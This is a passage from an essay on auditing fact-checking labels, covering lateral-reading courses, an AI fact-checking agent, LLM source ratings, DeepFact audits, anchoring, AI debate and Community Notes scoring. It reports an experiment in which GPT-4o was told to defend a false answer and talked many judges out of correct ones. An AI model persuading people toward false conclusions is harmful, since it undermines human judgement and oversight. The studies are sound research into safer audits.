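Brodsky and colleagues compared 136 first-year students who learned lateral reading in a civics course with 94 who took the usual course. Each of the four instructors taught both versions, which limits the effect of differences between teachers. Nothing indicates that students were randomly assigned to sections, however. Over six class sessions and three homework assignments, the lateral reading group learned to look for trusted coverage, find the original, investigate the source and start again if they got stuck. In the tenth week, both groups judged how much to trust four online items and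 explained why. An answer counted as fully correct only if the student had searched outside the page and reached an acceptable level of trust.

| Type of problem | Fully right, taught students | Fully right, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Possible fake news | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph offered as evidence | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or medical clickbait | 24.3% | 0% |
| Claim from an interested organisation | 14.2% | 1.2% |

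The course clearly worked. After adjusting for other differences, Brodsky and colleagues estimate that it multiplied the odds of a fully right answer by 36 (95% interval 7 to 185). The ratio is so large mainly because the untaught students almost never succeeded. Taught students got an average of 1.07 out of four problems fully right, compared with 0.03 for untaught students, though 39% of the taught students got none fully right. In a second analysis, which also gave credit for partly right answers, the course multiplied the odds of a higher score by an estimated 5.7.

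By the test above, the course left much of the skill unspecified. Experts would probably have done far better, as the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study did on similar tasks, but nobody tested experts on these problems. The scoring may understate what the students could do, because students who searched but didn't mention it got no credit. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the low results, since two people who scored a sample of the answers reached a weighted kappa of 0.93, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

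Students did worst on the problem whose source was an organisation with a stake in the topic, such as a video about coal from the National Mining Association. Any level of trust from "low" to "high" was acceptable for that problem, so many of the failures probably came from not investigating the source rather than from choosing the wrong level. General knowledge about the media didn't make up for this. Before the course, the students answered 74% of media literacy questions correctly, but almost none of them read laterally.

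Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*, separated the search from the conclusion. They gave 87 students in a nutrition course four one-hour online modules with videos, exercises and recordings of someone checking a site. The average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no control group, so part of the rise could have another cause, such as practice with the test. The test covered social and political topics, so the students had to apply the method to new subjects, which is a strength of the study.

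In one problem, students judged whether a website that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change was trustworthy. Searching outside either of the two sites used would have turned up its funding from fossil fuel companies. Before the modules, three of the 87 students looked beyond the site, and afterwards 67 did. Of those 67, only 36 raised the right doubts. The other 31 still found the site credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

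Most novices can therefore learn the rule "leave the site" in a few hours. Recognising which findings should change their mind is a separate skill, and about half of the students who followed the rule did not manage it. It may still be possible to put that skill into words, since four hours is very little teaching and a module on funding and conflicts of interest might have helped many of the 31. Neither study tested whether students kept the habit, which matters because an auditor would need novices who still apply the rubric on the two-hundredth claim.

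### Whether examples can carry what rules cannot

Mike Caulfield, who wrote much of the material for the civics course and helped evaluate it, now argues that software can do most of this work. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an AI agent that he tuned on a couple of hundred examples. In November 2026 he ran it overnight, unattended, on 82 new photographs from X. He calls the resulting checks brilliant and says not one person in a thousand could do them.

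The examples he published are impressive. One photograph supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, it found the original photograph from a 2023 film set, in which he wears a T-shirt and a miniskirt. It matched the two pictures by the paper in his hand and the truck behind him.

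People usually credit expertise for observations like spotting the Xbox cases. But once the agent has pointed them out, anyone can check the shelf and the release date. Expertise that nobody can explain is therefore less of a problem when it produces evidence that others can verify. It is still a serious problem when the agent overlooks something, because then there is no evidence to check.

Caulfield says the results require human validation but gives no error rate. Even if he had verified all 82 checks and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. Many of the photographs were copies or variations of images that fact-checkers had already debunked. Finding those earlier checks is useful, as he points out, but it tests matching more than judgement. An audit would need to measure the error rate separately for photographs without an earlier check.

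The run also can't show how much the agent learned from examples. Caulfield says the agent's design draws on eight years of building automated fact-checkers, so it may also depend a good deal on explicit methods. A direct test would compare three versions of the agent on new claims: one with written rules, one with examples and one with both. Experts would label the same claims without seeing the agent's answers.

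In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, with records of which ones people had chosen, such as news stories that editors put on the homepage and papers that won prizes. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared how well three methods predicted people's choices: programs that measure fixed features of a text, rubrics that a language model applies, and a model trained on the examples. They call the trained model's advantage over the rubrics the articulability gap.

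The gap appeared in every field. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in journalism, and less in creative writing and peer review. A sceptic could say that the rubrics were just poor, so the researchers estimated how much any undiscovered criteria would add:

remaining gain ≤ gain from the last round of new criteria × μ / (1 − μ) + an allowance for rare but valuable criteria

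Here μ is the share of proposals in the last round that were new. If that round improved prediction by 1 point and 20% of its proposals were new, the remaining gain would be about 1 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 points, plus the allowance. An auditor could use similar reasoning when revising a rubric. Once experts mostly repeat earlier criteria and the new ones barely improve agreement, further interviews are unlikely to help much.

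The gap also tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judgement, as one would expect if the gap came from a community's shared knowledge, though Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it does. The study is good evidence that examples can carry information that even thorough written criteria leave out. It is weaker evidence about factual labels, because an editor's choice of homepage story has no right answer in the way that a release date does. Most of the tasks also had thousands of examples, while Caulfield used about two hundred.

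### Why matching labels do not show a matching method

A model that learns from examples doesn't produce a rule that an auditor could inspect. An auditor can measure how often the model agrees with experts, but *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this measure alone can be misleading. In the study, six language models, all since superseded, rated 2,286 English-language news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The reference labels came from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate outlets against written criteria.

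The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on reliable outlets, and two models wrongly rejected about a third of them. Reliable outlets on the political right were more likely to be rejected than those in the centre or on the left.

Loru and colleagues then gave models only the site's web address. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A perfect score is 1.

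| Model | With the homepage | With the address only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o mini performed almost as well without the page it was supposed to judge. It had probably learned the outlets' reputations during training. If so, its ratings would agree with NewsGuard's without involving the same work.

Relying on reputation can be a reasonable method. Lateral readers look up a source's reputation too, and an expert who recognises a bad site at first sight may be remembering its reputation. But relying on remembered reputations is less accurate than investigating when those reputations are out of date. Suppose that 10 of 100 outlets have changed owners and standards, and that someone who investigates each outlet judges 95% of them correctly. A model that remembers reputations judges 95% of the 90 unchanged outlets correctly but only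 10% of the changed ones, or 86.5% overall. In an audit that happened to include only unchanged outlets, the two methods would look equally good.

In a second experiment, fifty Italian adults and a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 outlets that both could assess, the agents identified every unreliable outlet but did poorly on the reliable ones. The people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put transparency about ownership in their top three, while people often put it last and gave more weight to tone and style.

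Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace judgement with statistical approximation. The address-only result supports this for familiar outlets, but the comparison with people supports it less well. The participants were not experts, and the procedure had no step for looking the outlet up elsewhere, which is what a fact-checker would do first. The criteria that a model or person ranks as important may also differ from the ones they use. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the work, agents had a search tool but used it for only 20% to 23% of 71 outlets, perhaps partly because their instructions prohibited searching for other people's ratings or opinions of the outlet.

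An auditor can find out which method a system uses by testing it on items that the methods would label differently. For the reputation problem, these are outlets that recently changed hands, outlets too new to be in any model's training data, and known outlets with the name removed from the text. The auditor can also remove the document that supposedly decided a label. If the label stays the same and nothing else supports it, the system didn't need that document. The same tests apply to human experts, who may also be relying on a reputation they learned years ago.

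### Auditing with skills that no rubric captures

When a rubric item keeps failing, an auditor can supplement it with a bank of examples without waiting for someone to specify every skill. Each entry should contain the claim, the evidence available on the date, every expert's individual label and a short reason. Pairs of similar claims with different labels are especially useful, such as a quotation shortened harmlessly and one shortened so that it lost its condition, because novices can see from them where the boundary lies even if nobody can define it. With 200 examples, the auditor might show novices 150 and keep 50 hidden to test whether the examples help.

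Recorded precedents work better for questions of meaning. When auditors first decide whether money that settles a debt can be a "ransom", they write down the readings they accepted, the reason and any facts that would have changed their decision. Later auditors follow that precedent unless they can name a relevant difference. This makes labels more consistent, but it also repeats any mistake in the original decision, so auditors need a way to overrule a precedent and find the labels that relied on it. They will also disagree about whether a new claim is similar enough for the precedent to apply. Kekatos and colleagues found no stated standard for this matching problem, so two auditors should decide separately.

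Some claims should go to experts, and the auditor can set the conditions in advance:

- Two auditors accept different readings, and no precedent settles the matter.
- Specialists disagree, and the label depends on whom to believe.
- An auditor has followed the rubric correctly but thinks that the resulting label is wrong.

The last condition lets auditors use a hunch without letting it decide the label. The form needs one space for the label the rubric produces and another for the label the auditor would have chosen. If experts usually agree with the auditors where the two labels differ, the rubric is missing something, and those claims are the best place to look for it. If experts usually agree with the rubric, the hunches are unreliable and auditors can trust the rubric more.

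Experts should also receive some claims that met none of the conditions, because novices may not notice when a claim requires knowledge they lack. Suppose that 45 of 300 claims meet a condition and the auditor adds 30 at random from the rest. If two experts each spend half an hour on each of these 75 claims, the work takes 75 hours in total. An auditor without that much expert time could reduce the total number of claims, or audit only the kinds of claim on which novices with the rubric have already matched the experts.

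## What the auditor should see before judging

In a blind audit, the auditor judges a claim without seeing the machine's label. In an assisted audit, the auditor sees the label first, usually with the evidence and argument for it. Assistance can make the final labels more accurate, but it also leads auditors to accept some machine errors that they would have caught alone. The table compares four set-ups.

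| What the auditor sees | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | An independent answer, which also tests the machine's search | The work is slow, and auditors overlook evidence |
| The claim and the evidence | A quick test of whether the label follows from the evidence | Nobody looks for documents the machine missed |
| The claim, the machine's label and its argument | Facts and reasoning the auditor would have missed | A wrong label with a good argument can win the auditor over |
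| The claim and arguments for both sides | Objections to each argument | A settled claim can look open, and there is more to read |

### Specialists with and without the machine's verdicts

The best evidence for assisted audits comes from *DeepFact*, which recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. AI agents wrote long research reports on the students' questions, and the students judged about 40 claims from each report.

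To measure accuracy, the researchers hid 143 items with known answers among the 621 test claims. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence. For example, they swapped the names of two studies in one sentence and changed a rate of about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300 in another. The other 23 items were narrow claims that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

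Working alone, specialists were right on 60.8% of the known-answer items. Three rounds of auditing followed, each with a stronger AI agent. When the agent's verdict differed from the current label, the specialist read the agent's reasons and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

The paper also breaks down the specialists' decisions. The totals match the first audit round, and the percentages convert into these counts:

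| Who was right before the audit | Items | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 64 |
| Only the machine | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist | 23 | 19 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 |

The specialists adopted the machine's label 80% of the time when only they were wrong, and 17% of the time when only the machine was wrong. The audited labels were more accurate than the machine alone, which was right on 73% of the items, and the specialists alone, who were right on 61%.

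The zero in the last row is partly a result of the procedure, since only disagreements came up for audit.

### How much the improvement proves

Most of the 143 known-answer items were false, so someone who called them all unsupported would have scored 84%, more than the specialists scored after the first audit round. Part of the gain could therefore come from specialists becoming more suspicious rather than more accurate.

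The mix also makes it hard to say how the specialists would do on ordinary claims. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the test claims were unsupported. In that mix, the specialists would be right on about 97% of claims if all 13 of their mistakes in the final round were missed errors, but on only 59% if all 13 were true claims they wrongly rejected. The lower figure is unlikely, but the score of 90.9% doesn't rule it out. The 60.8% from the unaided round is just as uncertain, because the same people would have been right on 87% of ordinary claims if every mistake in that round was a missed error.

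The specialists also returned to the same claims over several rounds, and some of them would have corrected mistakes on a second look without the machine's help. *DeepFact* describes no group that repeated the task without the machine, so nobody knows how many. The 16 items that both the specialists and the machine got wrong don't show that second looks achieve nothing, because the specialists may have had no reason to reopen them. About a month later, the specialists gave the same label as before to 92.7% of the ordinary claims. This is weak evidence that the labels were right, because the specialists could see all the machine's verdicts as they relabeled the claims.

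The agent's advice also improved between rounds because the last round used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, which explains part of the rise from 80% to 91%. The 17% misled rate comes from four of 23 items, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. Every planted error had a definite answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes over meaning, such as the one over "ransom".

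### Better labels, fewer errors caught

An audit is also supposed to find the machine's errors, and seeing the machine's case can make auditors worse at this. In the first round of *DeepFact*, the machine was wrong on 39 known-answer items. The specialists had the right answer on 23 of these before they saw the machine's case and on 19 afterwards.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a much larger loss. They recruited 68 people through an online platform, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts supplied the reference labels by checking the claims against journal articles. In each of 448 sessions, a judge answered, discussed the claim with a single AI adviser for three rounds, and answered again. The adviser, GPT-4o, argued for whichever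 side the researchers had assigned, so it was right only about half the time.

| | Right before seeing the machine's case | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepFact*, machine wrong (39 items) | 59% | 49% |
| *DeepFact*, machine right (104 items) | 62% | 92% |
| Rahman and colleagues, adviser wrong (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |
| Rahman and colleagues, adviser right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |

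In both studies, people became much better at accepting correct labels and worse at rejecting wrong ones. The wrong adviser talked judges out of a correct answer in 71 of 140 cases (51%), compared with 17% for the specialists. The specialists knew the subject and had already looked for evidence themselves. The machine's errors in their study were also unintentional, whereas the adviser had instructions to defend a false answer. The 17% rate is probably the better guide for expert auditors, and the 51% rate suggests the risk for lay auditors who face a persuasive model.

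The adviser study also gives a rough idea of how much a second look improves accuracy by itself. In the 225 sessions where the adviser argued for the judge's own initial answer, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. Reconsidering therefore probably explains little of the gain in *DeepFact*, although an adviser who agrees may discourage judges from changing their minds.

The estimated error rate depends on whether the auditor reports an answer given before or after seeing the machine's case. In the first round of *DeepFact*, the machine was wrong on 27% of the known-answer items. The specialists' unaided answers differed from its labels on 44% of them, because many of the disagreements were the specialists' mistakes. After seeing the machine's case, they rejected only 19% of the labels. The correction for auditors' mistakes described earlier works for either kind of answer, but the auditor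 has to measure the two rates it uses separately for blind and assisted answers.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it with 410 annotators, who marked themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 quotations about Covid and vaccination in New York. One group worked alone, and other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

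A majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's own score. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, the other model in the study, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from four quotations to 19, enough to change what a researcher would conclude about people's reasons for getting vaccinated.

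These annotators may not have been wrong to follow GPT-4's suggestions, since the themes have no established right answer and a suggestion can remind someone of a theme they overlooked. But their labels no longer provided an independent test of GPT-4. Agreement between auditors is also weaker evidence when they agree because they saw the same suggestions. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, the five annotators unanimously chose 38% of the suggested labels, up from 8% without help.

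The suggestions also did not save time. Annotators in the main test took 54 seconds per quotation without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, so an auditor's confidence is a poor sign that assistance has worked.

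Some researchers validate a model's labels by having people correct them. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. The researchers then tried a round without the model's labels, but went back to showing them for the remaining 160 texts. Agreement measured while annotators can see the model's labels probably overstates how often they would choose the same labels on their own.

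Auditors can be swayed by a colleague's answer as well as by a machine's. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate. Auditors should therefore not see one another's answers either.

An earlier experiment found that wrong machine verdicts mislead ordinary readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about 13.

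ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 13 percentage points. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly because readers believed more of the true ones. ChatGPT rarely confirmed true headlines, so the comparison partly reflects its accuracy rather than how people respond to machines.

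Belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points. There were only two such headlines, so the exact figure means little, but the increase matters for contested claims because someone who reads "not enough evidence" may take it to mean the claim could well be true.

### Arguments for both sides

Giving the auditor two opposing cases can reduce anchoring. Rahman and colleagues ran another 448 sessions in which two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim for three rounds while the judge asked questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with the single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

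Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges who began with low confidence, 41% of those with a correct answer abandoned it after talking to the single adviser, compared with 12% after a debate. Debate was not clearly better at correcting wrong answers. Judges with low confidence corrected 62% of their wrong answers after a debate and 54% after talking to the adviser, while highly confident judges corrected 33% and 42%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

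The comparison is hard on the single adviser, because few people would use a machine that is wrong half the time. The rates in the table above give a rough estimate of how judges would do with a better one. If q is the share of claims on which the adviser is right, then:

judges' accuracy = 0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

An adviser that was right 70% of the time would match the debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, the judges would be right on about 79% of claims, compared with the debate's 70%, but they would do better still by copying the adviser every time. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a more accurate adviser in the same way, but they would probably trust it more.

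Debate still has an advantage when the main aim is to catch errors, as long as someone rechecks the labels that the judges reject. With a single adviser, judges were right on only 37% of the claims where the adviser was wrong. After a debate, they were right on 70% of all claims. If that rate holds whether or not a machine's label is correct, judges would catch 70% of its errors but also reject 30% of its correct labels, compared with 16% after hearing a single adviser who was right.

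The claims in this experiment were controversial among the public, but each had an established answer, so one debater was always wrong. In a dispute over meaning, such as the one over "ransom", a debate could show the auditor the different readings and the facts each depends on, but the auditor should not have to name a winner. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was statistically clear only for judges with mainstream views on Covid, so the choice of auditors also matters (the next section deals with divided panels).

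Showing the auditor two written explanations takes fewer resources than holding a live debate. In *DeepFact*, experts compared the original explanation with the machine's for 17 disputed labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in six cases and the machine's in four, and could not decide in the other seven. Hiding the source prevents auditors from favouring or distrusting an argument because a machine wrote it.

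### What agreement on a shared passage measures

Giving auditors the evidence without the label is faster, but the resulting agreement figures can be misleading. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim using up to ten web pages that a program had selected. To validate the results, two other people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them.

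Those two people received the passage that the original annotators had used, so the 94% shows only that people who read the same passage usually draw the same conclusion. To test whether they would have found that passage, or a better one, the second group would have to start from the claim alone and do its own search.

In the same paper, six language models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they received the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find the relevant text among several pages. A test that supplied the passage would have made the weaker models look nearly as good as the stronger ones, and it could do the same for human auditors.

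Some of the 559 claims labeled "not enough information", out of 1,913 in total, may also have received that label only because the ten pages lacked the evidence needed to judge them. A wider search might have settled some of these claims. The program had left out PDF files, for instance, because long documents would have taken annotators too much time.

Restricting the search makes an audit cheaper. The three annotations together cost about $7.50 a claim and took three minutes each. *DeepFact* required more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim, including the later audit rounds. Its specialists earned about $30 an hour, so a claim would cost roughly $13 if everyone involved were paid at that rate. An audit of 300 claims would then cost about $2,250 by the first method and $3,800 by the second. Generating the machine's case costs much less. The *DeepFact* checker cost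 $1.16 a claim with GPT-4.1, or $0.21 when it checked related claims in groups of ten.

### Judging first and looking afterwards

None of these experiments compared judging first with seeing the machine's case first, so the order below is inferred from their results. It preserves the auditor's independent answer and still lets the auditor learn from the machine.

1. Give the auditor the claim, the cut-off date and only as much context as the claim needs to make sense. Niwa and colleagues found that showing models the whole chatbot answer can bias them. One small model's share of "supported" labels rose from 54% to 93%. Nobody ran the same test on people, but leaving out the rest of the answer costs little.

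2. Have the auditor search independently and record a label, a confidence rating and the evidence. The form should then lock this answer.

3. Show the machine's evidence without its label, and have the auditor record any change. A change at this point usually means that the auditor had missed a document.

4. Show the machine's label and argument, and record a final answer. An auditor who changes the label should name the fact or the step in the reasoning that justified the change. If there isn't one, a second auditor should judge the claim.

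5. If the auditor and the machine still disagree, or the auditor considers the claim contested, obtain the best case for each side and pass both to a second auditor without saying which is the machine's.

The evidence in step 3 has to be something the auditor can open, because a phrase like "experts agree" gives them nothing to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined about 369,000 chatbot answers that users later accepted, questioned or disputed. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, although the saved conversations may have lost some links.

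Steps 3 to 5 are necessary for every claim on which the blind answer and the machine's label differ. The auditor should also apply them to a random sample of the other claims, because shared mistakes produce no disagreement. The first audit round of *DeepFact* shows what recording both answers can reveal:

| Blind answer | Final answer | Items | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the machine's label | Rejects it | 27 | 19 |
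| Rejects the machine's label | Accepts it | 36 | 4 |
| Accepts the machine's label | Accepts it | 80 | 16 |

When specialists kept their objection after seeing the machine's case, they were right 70% of the time, so these labels are the first to correct. An audit that recorded only final answers would have missed the four errors in the second row. Even a blind audit would have missed the 16 errors in the third row, which only new evidence or a different auditor could have exposed. The proportions will differ elsewhere, because most of these items contained planted errors.

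The extra step takes a manageable amount of time. In *DeepFact*, the first round of auditing took about a third as much total time as the blind round before it. Per claim, reading the machine's case and deciding whether to accept it took a little over half as long as judging from scratch.

Known-answer items can show whether the second look does more good than harm. Some should include a machine case that calls a false claim true, and others a case that calls a true claim false, since auditors may resist one kind of mistake better than the other. The rest should have correct machine labels. If about 17% of wrong cases mislead auditors, measuring that rate to within 10 points takes roughly 54 items with a wrong machine case, more than twice the 23 available in *DeepFact*. The auditors should know that some cases are deliberately wrong, and whoever runs the audit must remove those items before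 publishing any labels.

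## Auditing with a politically divided panel

An auditor who judges blind still has political views, and these can affect which reading of a contested claim seems natural, which source seems trustworthy and how much evidence seems enough. In the ransom case, the only expert willing to use the word worked for a right-leaning think tank. Her affiliation doesn't show she was wrong, but readers would have reason to doubt a panel whose members all shared her politics or all opposed them.

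Suppose a machine labels 200 claims correctly. Half the labels help party A, by supporting its claims or refuting its opponent's, and half help party B. Auditors wrongly reject 5% of the labels that help their own party and 15% of those that help the other.

| Panel | Rejected labels that help A | Rejected labels that help B | What the audit would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters only | 5 | 15 | 10% wrong, mostly in B's favour |
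| B's supporters only | 15 | 5 | 10% wrong, mostly in A's favour |
| Half from each party | 10 | 10 | 10% wrong, no bias |

A balanced panel removes the false impression that the automated labels favour one party. However, the panel still reports an error rate of 10% when the true rate is zero, because the total still includes correct labels that each side wrongly marked as errors.

Reporting the results by group shows where the bias comes from. If supporters of A and B each mostly reject labels that help the other side, the bias is in the auditors. With 100 labels of each type, though, the 10-point difference within one group has a margin of error of about 8 points.

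A stricter remedy is to accept a label only if auditors from both parties accept it. Suppose one supporter of each party judges every label independently, and auditors accept 95% of the correct labels that help their side and 85% of those that help the other. Both would accept a correct label 0.95 × 0.85 = 81% of the time, so the rule would reject 19% of correct labels, compared with 10% under a single auditor. But it would stop more wrong labels. If auditors accept 40% of the wrong labels that help their side and 20% of those that help the other, a single auditor accepts 30% on average, while the pair accepts 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%.

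### Small balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

Politically balancing a panel would not be worthwhile if it meant replacing good auditors with bad ones. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested how well the judgments of politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans match those of professional fact-checkers. Facebook supplied articles that its software had selected because they were widely shared, covered civic or health topics, or were likely to mislead. The researchers used 207 whose headline or opening made a factual claim.

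Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online. All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%, which gives a kappa of 0.38. Their numerical accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

The 1,128 ordinary participants each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening alone, spending about 36 seconds on each. Half of them also saw the publisher's name. Among those who did, the average rating of a politically balanced group of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly below 0.62. With groups of 22, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

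The crowd did not really beat the professionals, because the two figures measure different things. The 0.62 compares one fact-checker with another, while the 0.66 compares the crowd with the average of three, which is less erratic than any one of them. If the fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker would be:

0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.57

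A group of 22 people who did no research comes close to the 0.62 that a second professional would achieve.

The crowd did worse on articles that divided the professional fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues measured how often a group of 26 people would rate a randomly chosen true article higher than one that was not true. Groups that saw the publisher did so 86% of the time overall. Depending on whether people saw the publisher, the figure was 90% to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% to 78% for the others. The lower range is the better guide for an audit of contested claims.

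Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on articles that weren't political. Republicans may have judged less accurately, or the fact-checkers may have shared more of the Democrats' assumptions, and agreement figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The sample also wasn't representative of either party. The more important result for choosing a panel is that a group of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced group of 26. Many individual errors cancel out in a group of that size, so balancing the panel reduces accuracy only slightly.

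These results depend on conditions that an auditor would have to reproduce. The researchers assigned the articles, so partisans could not pick the ones they wanted to rate poorly. The United States also has two parties of similar size, and Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

X can't balance its raters in this way, because volunteers choose which Community Notes to rate. Its scoring program instead estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share its viewpoint. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by staff of what was then Twitter, describe the method under the feature's original name. The program predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, from four terms:

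predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general level reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and leniency allows for individuals who are more generous than most. The program receives no information about anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best predict all the ratings, so it assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate alike.

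Only the helpfulness term counts towards whether a note is displayed. In the 2022 version, X displayed notes for which this term was at least 0.40 and labelled notes "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters and 20 right-leaning raters judge two notes. The general level is 0.20, every rater's leniency is zero, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

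| Note | Helpful, say left raters | Helpful, say right raters | Helpful, say all raters | Helpfulness term | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |

For note A, the terms reproduce the two groups' ratings:

- left: 0.20 + 0 + 0.35 + (−1 × −0.40) = 0.95
- right: 0.20 + 0 + 0.35 + (1 × −0.40) = 0.15

A simple vote would put A ahead by nine points. Under the model, B passes the threshold and A does not, because most of A's raters share its viewpoint, which accounts for much of its support.

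This calculation leaves out a penalty on large values, which matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose only left-leaning raters have judged a third note, and they rate it 0.60 above the general level. Their ratings alone can't show whether the note is helpful or just suits the left. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the helpfulness term plus 0.03 times the square of the note's viewpoint term. It is lowest when helpfulness accounts for 0.10 of the 0.60 and viewpoint for 0.50, so the note stays hidden until people on the right approve of it too.

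Wojcik and colleagues compared this approach with an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". They surveyed Twitter users who didn't take part in the programme. Democrats rated the notes selected by the new method about 3 percentage points higher than those selected by the earlier rule, and Republicans rated them about 10 points higher. This narrowed the partisan gap, but in a later survey nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

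Some of the agreement also comes from deciding whose ratings count. The 2022 program scored the notes once, removed people whose earlier ratings had matched the outcome less than 66% of the time, and scored the notes again. Together with a filter on people who had written poor notes, this removed about half of the raters. This filtering keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it can also remove people who are often in the minority and right. The model gives the remaining raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose changing this in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*.

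### A field test of AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, which people then rate in the usual way. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one for three months. Grok 4 Fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the program's 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. X labels AI notes, so raters could know which ones AI had written.

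The raters were grouped by viewpoint score, which in practice closely follows political ideology. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right | 73% | 67% |

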